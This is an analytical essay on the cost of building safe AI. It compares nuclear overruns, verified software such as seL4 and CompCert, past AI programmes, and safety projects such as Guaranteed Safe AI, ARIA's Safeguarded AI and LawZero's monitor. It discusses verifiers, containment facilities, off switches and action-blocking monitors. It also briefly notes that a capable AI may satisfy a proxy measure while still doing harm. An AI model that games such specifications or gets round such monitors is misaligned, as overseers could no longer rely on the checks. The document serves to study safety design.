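The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia and the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina each set out to add two AP1000 reactors. Vogtle's owners began construction in 2009, expecting to spend $14 billion and finish in 2017. The design was new to the United States, and the builders struggled with wiring problems, faulty components and defects in parts that suppliers had made elsewhere. Westinghouse, which had designed the reactors and was building them, filed for bankruptcy in 2017. Vogtle's owners took over construction there, and the plant's two new reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024.

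Published totals for the cost of Vogtle differ. The US Energy Information Administration's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024) gives more than $30 billion. An Associated Press calculation, carried by Fox News, puts the owners' costs at $31 billion, or nearly $35 billion including the $3.7 billion Westinghouse paid them to be released from the project. Inside Climate News' *Two Years After Completion, Plant Vogtle Still Looms Over the Nuclear Debate* gives $36.8 billion. On these figures the overrun was between about 120 and 160 per cent. The lower figure is typical of nuclear plants in Oxford's database, although that database adjusts for inflation.

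The utilities building V.C. Summer stopped work in July 2017, after spending about $9 billion. Nuclear News' *V.C. Summer update* (2025) reports that the project was then about 64 per cent complete. Vogtle's final cost suggests that finishing it would have cost about $20 billion more, four times the $5 billion that a simple projection from the spending to that point would give. Customers of Santee Cooper, the state-owned utility that held part of the project, were still paying for it in 2024, when about 5 per cent of their electricity bills went towards the debt.

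Brookfield, an investment company and the majority owner of Westinghouse, has agreed to study whether it can finish the abandoned reactors at V.C. Summer. If it goes ahead, Santee Cooper will receive $2.7 billion, less than a third of what the utilities had spent, and keep about a quarter of the plant. Santee Cooper expects a final decision in early 2028, more than ten years after work stopped.

The two projects had the same design, contractor and safety regulator, so the safety standard cannot explain why one was finished and the other abandoned. Vogtle's owners were willing to keep paying after the contractor failed, and South Carolina's utilities were not.

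### What very reliable software has cost

Nearly all the cost of software is people's time. Charles Fishman's *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996) describes the group that wrote the flight software for NASA's Space Shuttle. The program had 420,000 lines, and its last eleven versions had a total of 17 errors. Fishman estimated that a commercial program of similar complexity would have 5,000. The group had 260 people and spent $35 million a year, or about $83 a year per line.

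These programmers relied on careful reviews and detailed specifications rather than on proofs that their software was correct. The specifications filled 40,000 pages, about one for every ten lines of the program. To let the Shuttle navigate by satellite, they had to change 6,366 lines, and the specification for that change filled 2,500 pages.

Formal verification replaces part of this effort with a proof. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what every other program can do. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that designing and writing its 8,700 lines took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. At 1,760 working hours a year, each line took about 27 minutes to design and write and four hours to prove correct.

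The proof shows that, for every possible input, the kernel's code does only what its specification allows. This rules out, for example, crashes and the memory errors that many attackers exploit. The team found 160 bugs in the code along the way, only 16 of them through testing.

The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions), the start-up code and about 600 lines written in a lower-level language worked properly. Researchers later removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. The proof does not cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations, or mistakes in the programs that run on top of the kernel.

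Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel to take much less work because the tools now existed. They estimated eight person-years to write it and prove it correct, about twice the effort for an ordinary kernel of that size. That would be a safety tax of around 100 per cent, compared with roughly 900 per cent for the first kernel.

CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its translations preserve a program's meaning, took even less work. Xavier Leroy put the effort at about three person-years in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009). The programs it produced ran about 12 per cent slower than those from a standard compiler with its usual optimisations. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested eleven compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. They found a few in parts of CompCert that the proof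 did not cover, but about six years of processor time spent on testing found no wrong translations in the verified parts.

Both are small programs by commercial standards. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a programme called HACMS in the 2010s to test whether the same methods could protect whole vehicles. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes the test on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. The engineers left much of its software unverified, but used seL4 to separate that software from the programs that mattered most. Professional attackers started with full control of one unverified part and could not break out of it or disrupt the rest.

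This is probably the most useful precedent for a safe AI project, because nobody knows how to verify everything a large neural network does. If a small verified component can contain a much larger unverified one, the cost of the proof depends on the size of the small component.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to contain AI systems in a similar way, by surrounding them with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Yoshua Bengio is a co-author, and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has funded work on the idea.

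One example is a system that designs DNA sequences for a laboratory to make. Engineers first build the world model, a mathematical description of what would follow from each thing the AI might do. Here it would describe how a molecule's structure relates to disease. The engineers then write the safety specification in terms of that model. It might set a limit on the risk that somebody could use a sequence to make a pathogen.

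The AI proposes a sequence, and the verifier checks it against the specification. The verifier may produce a complete proof or calculate a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. The laboratory makes only the sequences that pass. While the system runs, monitors check for signs that the world model is wrong, and a simpler backup takes over if they detect any.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of *n* steps that passes the check will remain safe with a probability of at least

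(1 − ε)^*n*

If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, the chance of getting through a hundred steps without one is about 90 per cent, but for a thousand steps it is only 37 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI for limited periods, after which it must be approved again or shut down.

Proponents think the approach is affordable partly because AI can do much of the proof work that currently requires rare specialists. They think this would be fairly safe, because an AI that sees only mathematics and code, and can act only by adding theorems to a library, has few opportunities to do harm. People would not have to trust or even understand its proofs, since a few hundred lines of ordinary code can check them.

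Another reason is that the expensive parts, the specifications and verification methods, can be reused. A developer who relies on testing has to pay for new tests with every new model. Once good specifications and methods exist, checking another model against them should cost much less. That would help because frontier AI systems are replaced quickly, and seL4's reusable tools are a precedent.

Narrow versions would also be useful on their own. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips with a provable off switch. A project could deliver these early as visible intermediate products.

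### Objections to the proposal

Critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, points out that an AI's actions affect people as well as physical objects, so the model must also cover how people think and behave. Writing the specification is just as difficult. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice requires a definition of harm and a way to predict what each listener will do. If engineers substitute something easier to measure, a capable AI may satisfy the measure and still do harm.

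Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but avoids overstating it. The model can also list many ways a person might behave, and the verifier can require the AI's action to be safe for all of them. They add that an AI can be very dangerous only if it can predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

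The last reply is correct, but it doesn't make the model easier to build. The argument from dangerous AI shows only that an accurate model could exist inside a machine, not that people could read and check it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. Allowing for a range of possible behaviours works only if the range is fairly small. If the model assumes a listener might do anything with a chatbot's answer, the verifier will have to reject almost every useful answer.

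A more mathematical objection is that checking an AI's behaviour for safety may take too much computing. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that the problem is "coNP-complete". For such problems, a single counterexample is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but no known method can always prove quickly that there are none. In the worst case, one may have to try nearly every input. A system with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

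Yao assumes that the AI can behave in arbitrarily complicated ways and that it must be safe for every possible input. Engineers can avoid both assumptions to some extent. Limits on checking arbitrary programs, like Rice's theorem, matter less for programs that people design to be checked, such as seL4 and CompCert. In Guaranteed Safe AI, the verifier can check one proposed action at a time, over a limited period, and reject any action it cannot prove safe, so it doesn't need a proof about everything the AI might ever do. This lowers performance, because the system will refuse some harmless actions.

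The proofs for seL4 and CompCert also worked because people had written the code and could state the purpose of each line. The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers. Engineers could prove that this arithmetic is correct and still not know what the network will do, because that depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose individually.

Worden compares such a network to a calculator that looks up its answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If the calculator gets 120 multiplications right, that is no evidence that it will get the next one right. Worden thinks a network has no description much simpler than the complete list of its numbers, so no amount of testing can justify general conclusions about it.

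This goes too far, because researchers have already proved some general properties of neural networks, though mostly for small networks and narrow properties. But the objection is a good reason not to expect a proof about a whole frontier model soon. Worden suggests leaving the network as it is and putting a provably safe guardrail around it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something very close to this, and they also point out that a specification for a whole system can be simpler than one for its parts. For example, engineers can require a self-driving car to keep a safe distance from obstacles, even though nobody can define exactly what its camera software should recognise as a pedestrian.

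The objections are therefore strongest against a general-purpose assistant that talks to the public, because its world model would have to include human society. They are much weaker when the AI's output is limited to a narrow type that engineers understand, such as DNA sequences, computer code or machine controls.

### What AI has made cheaper

In 2024, AI taking over proof work was still a forecast. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November,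 and Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed that one too in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

The seL4 proof has about 200,000 lines, written at about 10,000 per person-year. At that rate the first Riemann proof would have taken 1,700 person-years and the short version less than eight, so line count is evidently a poor measure of the work in a machine-written proof. Checking speed is more informative, because mathematicians can take years to agree on a long proof they have to read.

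Ordinary programming has become much cheaper too. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), one engineer did most of this with support from a team, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI for this rebuild cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, not counting salaries.

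These rewrites are not comparable with the Shuttle's software, because neither project aimed for an error rate anywhere near as low or set out to prove its code correct. They also had an unusual advantage, because the old program already showed what the new one should do. Dalrymple and colleagues list translation between programming languages among the more practical uses of their approach, because the specification can require the new program to behave like the old one. However, a faithful translation also reproduces the old program's mistakes.

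The Riemann hypothesis had an even better specification. Mathematicians can state it in one sentence and agree on what every word means, so nobody had to decide what the AI should prove. The AI still had to find an extremely difficult proof.

AI is therefore removing the cost of writing code and finding proofs, which was most of the cost of seL4. People still have to decide what to prove, and this is easy to get wrong. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and an AI could prove that it does. The specification also needs to require that the output contain the same items as the input. AI can help by criticising a draft specification or finding cases where two drafts give different results. People still have to judge which draft matches what they want, and they may disagree about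 what a word like "harm" should mean.

Cheaper proofs help a safe project get funded more than they help it compete with careless rivals. If AI makes both programming and proving ten times cheaper, a verified system costs a tenth as much as before, and a charity or small laboratory may be able to afford one. But if proving took ten times as much work as programming, it still does, so a rival who skips the proof keeps the same relative advantage. That advantage shrinks only if AI cuts the cost of proofs by a larger factor than the cost of code.

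How much work a project saves by automating its proofs depends on how much work its specification takes. The seL4 team needed about four person-months to write theirs, because people had been building kernels for decades and knew what one should do. If automation had eliminated the 20 person-years of proof, the work of specifying and proving the kernel would have fallen by 98 per cent. A project that needed 20 person-years to define "safe" for its AI, and another 20 to prove that the AI met the definition, would save only half.

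## What happened to earlier large AI programmes

Governments and companies have funded ambitious AI programmes before. Four of the best known each ran for at least ten years. None produced the intelligent machine its backers had described, although all four built things that worked.

| Programme | Goal | Cost | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | Computers that reason from stored knowledge | ¥54 billion | 1982–92 | 1982–93 |
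| Strategic Computing (US) | Machines that see, understand speech and plan for the armed forces | $1 billion | About ten years | 1983–93 |
| Cyc (US) | A store of common sense that lets computers learn by reading | About $200 million | About ten years from 1984 | About 40 years |
| Human Brain Project (EU) | A computer simulation of the whole human brain | €607 million | 2013–23 | 2013–23 |

### Strategic Computing and its driverless vehicle

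Two officials at DARPA, the military research agency, disagreed about how to run Strategic Computing. Robert Kahn, who headed the computing office, wanted to pay for better chips, computers and AI software and see what they made possible. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would pay only for products with delivery dates. In its published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA took Cooper's approach. It promised a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle, and estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. According to Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, also titled *Strategic Computing* (2002), many members of Congress found Japan's Fifth Generation project more alarming than the Soviet Union.

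The driverless vehicle depended on machine vision, which was still a laboratory technique. DARPA expected that much faster computers, together with stored rules about what roads and obstacles look like, would make it good enough for driving. One experimental robot needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved along a corridor, so a 2-kilometre drive would have taken it three weeks. DARPA planned for speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour and estimated that this would require 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. The most powerful conventional computers at the time could run 30 to 40 million.

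The schedule was deliberately optimistic. Clinton Kelly, who ran the applications, asked vision researchers what they could achieve by when, and added about 20 per cent. They objected, and he settled for a schedule they still thought was too hard. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) gives the road-speed targets as 10 kilometres an hour in 1985 and 80 by 1990.

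Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the contract to build the vehicle in August 1984, and DARPA then added a demonstration for the following May. Several of the research groups that were supposed to supply the vision software did not have contracts until later in 1985, so the engineers used mostly off-the-shelf equipment. A video camera filmed the road, and a program found the road's edges, calculated a line down the middle and steered the vehicle along it. In May 1985 the vehicle covered 1,016 metres in just under 18 minutes, which is slower than walking pace. DARPA said it was 100 times faster than any earlier vehicle of its kind.

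Progress then became harder. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and the low autumn sun glinting on pebbles in the road all confused the vision system. The engineers had hoped to use one method of finding the road but tried four in turn. The first sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself, the second worked only on flat ground, the third failed on curves, and the fourth was too slow for the vehicle's computers. Demonstrations also took up most of the engineers' time. In the two months before one demonstration they ran more than 400 tests, which left few chances to try the researchers' newer and riskier software.

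In the summer of 1987 the vehicle drove across open country on a route it had chosen itself, which no autonomous vehicle had done before. That November it reached 20 kilometres an hour on a road and steered around plastic bins at up to 8 kilometres an hour. The schedule in Leighty and Lane had set a target for 1986 of up to 20 kilometres an hour on a course with obstacles. A review panel visited the site the day after the November demonstration, and one member called the work "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988. The first phase had cost over $13 million, and the army, which was supposed to use the result, had shown little interest.

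Carnegie Mellon University had meanwhile fitted out a van for the same research. It had offered to build two for less than $1.2 million. A successor that used neural networks, a technique Strategic Computing had mostly passed over, reached 100 kilometres an hour on a highway. In 1995, according to The Robot Report, another of the university's vehicles steered itself for 98.2 per cent of a trip across the United States. Driving on a highway is much easier than driving on a battlefield. Still, DARPA's basic idea was sound, and its mistake was to promise dates for something nobody yet knew how to do.

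Other parts of the programme did better. The plan called for a system that recognised sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary by 1988, and Carnegie Mellon had one with 95 per cent accuracy in 1987. However, it took ten times as long to process a sentence as a person took to say it. A planning system for the Pacific Fleet did in 90 minutes what had taken the staff 15 hours. But DARPA never got a general-purpose "expert system", a program that applies rules collected from human specialists, and by the early 1990s it had replaced the goal of machine intelligence with the goal of building very fast computers.

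Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme's parts never connected. They argue that managers can coordinate something as complicated as the Apollo spacecraft if all the components exist or are within reach, but nobody can make a timetable for fitting together components that still have to be invented. This seems right, and it applies to any safe AI design that needs several inventions at once. The programme also lost its leaders early. Kahn and Cooper had both left by the end of 1985, and their successors had other ideas about its purpose.

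### Three other long programmes

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry backed a narrower approach in its Fifth Generation project. *Aim of the Project* explains that the project adopted logic programming as its basic language. In logic programming, people write down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. A computer can often try several rules at once, so the researchers also designed machines with many processors working in parallel. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, with about 100 young engineers. The encyclopaedia article *Fifth Generation Computer* puts spending up to 1994 at nearly ¥57 billion, but only $320 million. Most of the difference between the dollar figures comes from the exchange rate.

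The researchers built the parallel machines and their software, finishing about a year late. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, credited them with showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing hardware and software. He also thought the economic impact so far was "probably close to zero", though it might become enormous later, and that the public had mistaken the project's long-term vision for its actual targets. This defence has some merit, but it is hard to disown a vision that helped to win the funding. Funding ended because the planned work was over. The ministry then funded a neural network project at a similar level, so the disappointment did not stop it from supporting AI.

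The computer scientist Douglas Lenat led Cyc. He thought AI programs failed because they lacked common sense, so his team wrote it down by hand, rule by rule. Lenat (1995) gives examples: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading once it had enough rules. In 1986 he estimated that it would need at least 250,000 rules and at least 1,000 person-years of work, probably 2,000.

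According to Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, it took 2,000 person-years and $200 million over 40 years, and produced 30 million rules. Lenat's upper estimate of the work was therefore almost exactly right. But his team wrote 120 times as many rules as his minimum, and Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever became generally intelligent. A project can keep to its labour budget and still fail if the estimate rests on a wrong idea of how much is enough.

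A group of large American companies, which had pooled their research money to compete with Japan, paid for Cyc's first ten years. Lenat then moved the project to his own company, Cycorp. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) reports that the company sold services mainly to pay for Cyc, which most venture capitalists would have given up on long before. By 2016 Cycorp was working with banks to detect insider trading. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the company explains that it interviewed each customer's experts and added their knowledge to the system.

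The Human Brain Project grew out of the neuroscientist Henry Markram's proposal to simulate an entire human brain on a supercomputer. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* gives 2023 as the target date. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project was controversial from the start and received €607 million of a promised €1 billion. Laboratories competed for grants in each of four funding phases.

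The Human Brain Project did not simulate a brain. The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) lists digital brain atlases, simulation software and brain-inspired computer chips among the project's achievements, and its researchers published more than 3,000 papers and other works. The EU let the project end on schedule. It was neither abandoned nor a success, because its backers got the ten years of research they paid for but not the brain simulation that had made the project famous.

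### Did broken promises cause the AI winters?

"AI winters" are periods when funding for AI fell sharply, and the usual explanation is that researchers promised too much. DARPA's records, as Roland and Shiman present them, only partly support that explanation.

American funding for AI first fell in the 1970s. In 1970 Congress barred the Defense Department from paying for basic research. It repealed the rule a year later, but the department largely kept following it. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, demanded practical results from AI researchers and cut speech research drastically when it missed its targets. But DARPA's total budget, adjusted for inflation, had been shrinking since 1970, by which time the Vietnam War had turned many people against military spending. Missed targets affected which researchers lost funding, but DARPA would have made cuts even if every target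 had been met.

The 1986 cuts had even less to do with AI. Congress passed a law that reduced spending across the government to balance the budget, and Strategic Computing lost money as a result. The plan called for about $550 million from 1985 to 1988, but the programme received about $407 million. DARPA's managers protected AI better than computer design, whose 1986 budget fell by more than a third.

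Disappointment with AI directly helped cause the next round of cuts. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought that AI lacked fundamental ideas and that money could not produce them. He compared the search for machine intelligence to rowing to the moon. His office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Strategic Computing as a whole still had its largest budget in 1988, because Schwartz was moving money into parallel computers. He also gave more to speech recognition, where researchers could measure their progress, and to Carnegie Mellon's vehicle.

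A safe AI project's funders might also run short of money for reasons unrelated to its work, or a new official might not believe in its approach. Measurable progress is some protection against a sceptical official but very little against a shortage of money.

### How much four cases can prove

Four failures out of four is weak evidence about how often large AI programmes succeed. If half of them succeeded, four picked at random would all fail one time in sixteen. If 30 per cent succeeded, all four would fail about one time in four.

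Like the ten programmes in the earlier comparison, these four are famous cases rather than a random sample. They are also not independent, because fear of the Fifth Generation project helped both Strategic Computing and Cyc get funding. All three relied heavily on hand-written rules when computers were slow. In *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern suggests that many of Strategic Computing's goals were premature, and the same may be true of the other two programmes. If so, the three failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

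Like the statistics on completed projects, these cases are little help in judging whether a safe AI project can find funding. They do show that some funders will pay for ten years of AI research with an uncertain result. All four programmes had such funding and none reached its main goal, so their main problem was the science. For a safe AI project, this makes the second requirement, a working system that passes its tests, look harder to meet than the first, funding.

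### Paying for AI one product at a time

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, developed very differently. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained a network on two graphics cards and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google bought their small company within months. Over the next few years technology companies used such networks to improve photo search, speech recognition and translation, which gave them reasons to train bigger ones. OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, had 117 million parameters. GPT-3, released two years later, was about 1,500 times as large. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 before retraining it as InstructGPT.

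Nobody in 2012 had to approve a design, budget or completion date for today's systems. At each step, investors and managers could look at a working model and decide whether to pay for a larger one. Sales often did not cover the cost of the next model, but they helped persuade investors to pay the rest. If progress had stopped in 2016, the companies would still have had better photo search, whereas a half-finished brain simulation is of little use to anyone except researchers.

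The comparison is somewhat unfair to the four programmes. Deep learning is a whole field, with many companies trying many things, and it looks like a good investment partly because we know it worked. Cyc also funded itself by selling intermediate products, for about three decades, but it never reached its goal. Deep learning differed because making a neural network larger improved both the product and the underlying technology, whereas much of Cycorp's paid work consisted of entering one customer's knowledge. Selling products keeps a project funded, but it brings the goal closer only if the products and the goal need the same work.

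Public funders can pay in stages too. Stephen Squires, who ran the computer-design part of Strategic Computing, gave promising ideas small sums and increased them only as the machines proved scalable. This approach saves money even if the early stages produce nothing to sell. Suppose a hypothetical safe AI project costs €1 billion and has a one in four chance of working. A funder who pays it all in advance spends an average of €4 billion for each success. If a first stage costing €100 million exposes half of the designs that would fail, and the funder drops them, average spending per attempt falls to about €660 million and the cost of each success to about €2.65 billion.

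### Whether a safe AI project could do the same

Some safe designs suit this kind of funding well. A system that monitors other AIs can be useful while it is still fairly weak, as long as its customers know what it misses. Narrow versions of Guaranteed Safe AI, such as the DNA synthesiser, are also suitable. Building them would give engineers practice in writing specifications.

A safe AI project is harder to fund if its safety argument holds only once every part is in place. A verifier without a reliable world model guarantees nothing, so the project would have no safe version of its main system to sell until the end. It could still sell tools it made along the way, but selling unsafe versions of the system would defeat its purpose. The company Safe Superintelligence has decided to sell nothing until it has built safe AI.

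Such a design rules out early sales of the main system but not early tests, and a patient funder could pay for those in stages. Staging saves money only if the tests expose bad designs early. If bad designs can fail only once the system is very capable, early tests will expose few of them, and the funder will still pay nearly the full cost of a project that may fail.

Relying on early products could draw a safe AI project away from safety work. Martin Marietta's engineers on the driverless vehicle spent their time on whatever the next demonstration required, and a project that depends on sales could similarly drift towards features that customers notice. Customers notice faster answers much more easily than a lower chance of disaster. A separate safety research budget that does not depend on sales could limit the drift, but somebody would have to keep funding it even when the products do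 badly.

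## Projects founded to build safe AI

Four projects have made safe AI their main purpose and do not rely on early products to pay for it. Donors, governments and investors fund them, on very different scales:

| Project | Start | Original goal | Money | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (US) | 2000 | A theory of safe AI, then a system built from it | About $7 million a year recently | Gave up the goal around 2022, now campaigns on policy |
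| Safeguarded AI (UK) | 2024 | Frontier AI in a secure facility, producing systems with proofs of safety | £59 million | Builds verification tools, mainly for cybersecurity |
| Safe Superintelligence (US and Israel) | 2024 | A safe AI far more capable than people | $7 to 8 billion, reportedly | No product or paper |
| LawZero (Canada) | 2025 | An AI that makes honest predictions and monitors other AIs | Over US$35 million in gifts, up to C$300 million from governments | A mathematical framework, first products planned for 2027 |

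### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Singularity Institute, whose plan critics had just called too slow to win the race, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and continued to work on theory. MIRI (2018) described itself as a research non-profit in mathematics and computer science, and most of its budget went on researchers' salaries. One of its topics was "embedded agency", which covers two problems that the usual mathematics of decision-making leaves out. A chess program can treat the board as separate from itself, but an AI in the real world runs on a computer that its own actions might alter. It is also too small to hold a complete model of a world that includes it.

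For years MIRI could plan only a short way ahead. MIRI (2017) expected to enter 2019 with about nine months of spending in reserve if it hired as planned, even after a $1.25 million instalment of a grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder. It received major donations in 2020 and 2021, at about the time its leaders lost faith in the research. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its director, wrote that the work he had been most hopeful about, an attempt to build AI on foundations other than the usual training of neural networks, had largely failed. MIRI (2024) recalls that it scaled back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy, which is partly why it could go six years without a fundraiser.

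MIRI (2025) summarises the period from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on building very capable AI without a catastrophe. This slightly simplifies the history, since Yudkowsky's 2008 essay describes a time when he was willing to build AI first.

The research cost little compared with large programmes. Even if MIRI had spent $7 million in each of those 22 years, the total would be about $154 million, and its early budgets were far smaller. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of what a well-funded theoretical project could do. But the researchers stopped because they no longer expected the work to succeed. Donors had not withdrawn, and no rival had yet built a superhuman AI.

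MIRI now warns that the race to build such systems is heading for disaster. It promotes the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, briefs politicians and studies how countries could check that others are keeping an AI agreement. Its communications team has grown from five people to thirteen, according to *MIRI Newsletter 125*.

The new work attracts money, though unevenly. MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal gave spending of about $7.1 million for that year, reserves of $10 million and a likely 2026 budget of $8 million. The appeal aimed to raise $6 million. MIRI's closing update reports just over $1.6 million from donors, plus matching funds, so even if the matching doubled the donations, the total was little more than half the target. MIRI then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. *Announcing major new donations,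 and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) says MIRI's reserves have roughly tripled, which would cover more than three years at the planned rate.

These donors are funding a campaign against building superhuman AI under present conditions, so their donations are poor evidence that a project to build a safe one could raise as much.

### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) chose David Dalrymple, lead author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, to direct a £59 million programme based on similar ideas. Some teams would develop a mathematical language for describing the world and stating safety requirements, and the software to use it. Others would apply the results to energy networks, clinical trials and similar problems. Connecting the two required machine learning work to get frontier AI to produce the models and proofs inside a secure facility that released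 only checked results.

ARIA planned to give this job to a single organisation. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million for work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. The winner had to be a British non-profit with very strong computer security, a board whose only mission was to serve humanity, and promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA excluded companies and universities from hosting the work directly because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. Applicants could write up to 10 pages on the technical plan and up to 40 on the organisation. ARIA had already paid for a few teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

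Nobody received the £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought commercial developers would "soon by default" supply many of the abilities he had wanted to fund. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues that he would probably not select any team. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed when they called him.

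ARIA changed the applications next. It had intended to pick two to four areas in July 2026 and to have products or pilot schemes in use by the end of 2027. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few, but it cancelled the second round of funding and shifted the money mainly to cybersecurity.

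Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall, with a mathematical proof that it works, that would protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In its current call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA asks teams to build such components in eight-week rounds, with a separate team attacking each one.

Dalrymple also stepped down as director and became a technical adviser. His successor, Nora Ammann, had helped to run the programme since before its launch, so there was more continuity than at Strategic Computing, where new leaders had different ideas about the programme's purpose. The revised plan followed in May 2026.

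### Overtaken, or made cheaper?

Dalrymple's explanation suggests that the plan became cheaper, since ARIA no longer has to pay to develop what others will sell. The £18 million was about 30 per cent of the budget. His forecast has held up well so far, as commercial models have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. The tools ARIA still funds also become more useful as the models using them improve. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train their models with these tools, because a program that checks proofs is much harder to fool than a set of test cases.

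But the £18 million was also meant to pay for an independent non-profit that would keep frontier AI inside a secure facility and release only checked results. ARIA dropped that as well, although the commercial developers that supply models able to write proofs do not supply such an institution.

*Safeguarded AI*, the main page of ARIA's programme, gives a reason that fits the less comfortable reading. The programme had assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, a hypothesis ARIA now calls false. If anybody can get a dangerous AI elsewhere, a checkpoint between such an AI and the public no longer protects everyone, only the people who choose to use it.

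Proof-writing became cheaper, and developments made the plan to contain frontier AI outdated. If cheaper proof-writing had been the only change, ARIA could have kept its original aim and spent the £18 million on the secure facility. Instead, it chose a narrower aim that it could reach sooner.

The award may have been too small in any case. It was £9 million a year for an organisation that might not yet exist, while training a single frontier model often costs more than $100 million. ARIA saw the risk when it wrote the call, because it asked applicants to predict how much of their progress would come from general improvements in AI.

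ARIA's decision to stop when it did was good management. It had paid for proposals and then declined to pay for the project, which is how staged funding is supposed to work. The episode also suggests checking whether other safe AI projects need their own specialised AI. Such a plan can be out of date before the staff are in place, whereas tools that any AI can use benefit from competitors' progress.

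### LawZero

LawZero's Scientist AI is meant to estimate what is true and what will happen, without goals of its own. It would first be used to check other companies' AI agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and block the action if the probability is above a set limit. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional essay from November 2026, names Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples of systems it could monitor.

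This design lets LawZero avoid most of the race to build the most capable AI first, because it can offer the monitor to whichever developer is ahead. But the monitor has to predict the consequences of actions taken by that developer's AI systems, which becomes harder as the systems improve.

The monitor also has to be accurate. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor blocks 95 per cent of the harmful actions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It stops 95 harmful actions and misses five, but it also blocks about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99 per cent of its alarms are false. A higher threshold for blocking would mean fewer interruptions but more missed harm. Companies would have to deal with the false alarms every day, so this part of the safety tax could determine whether they use the product.

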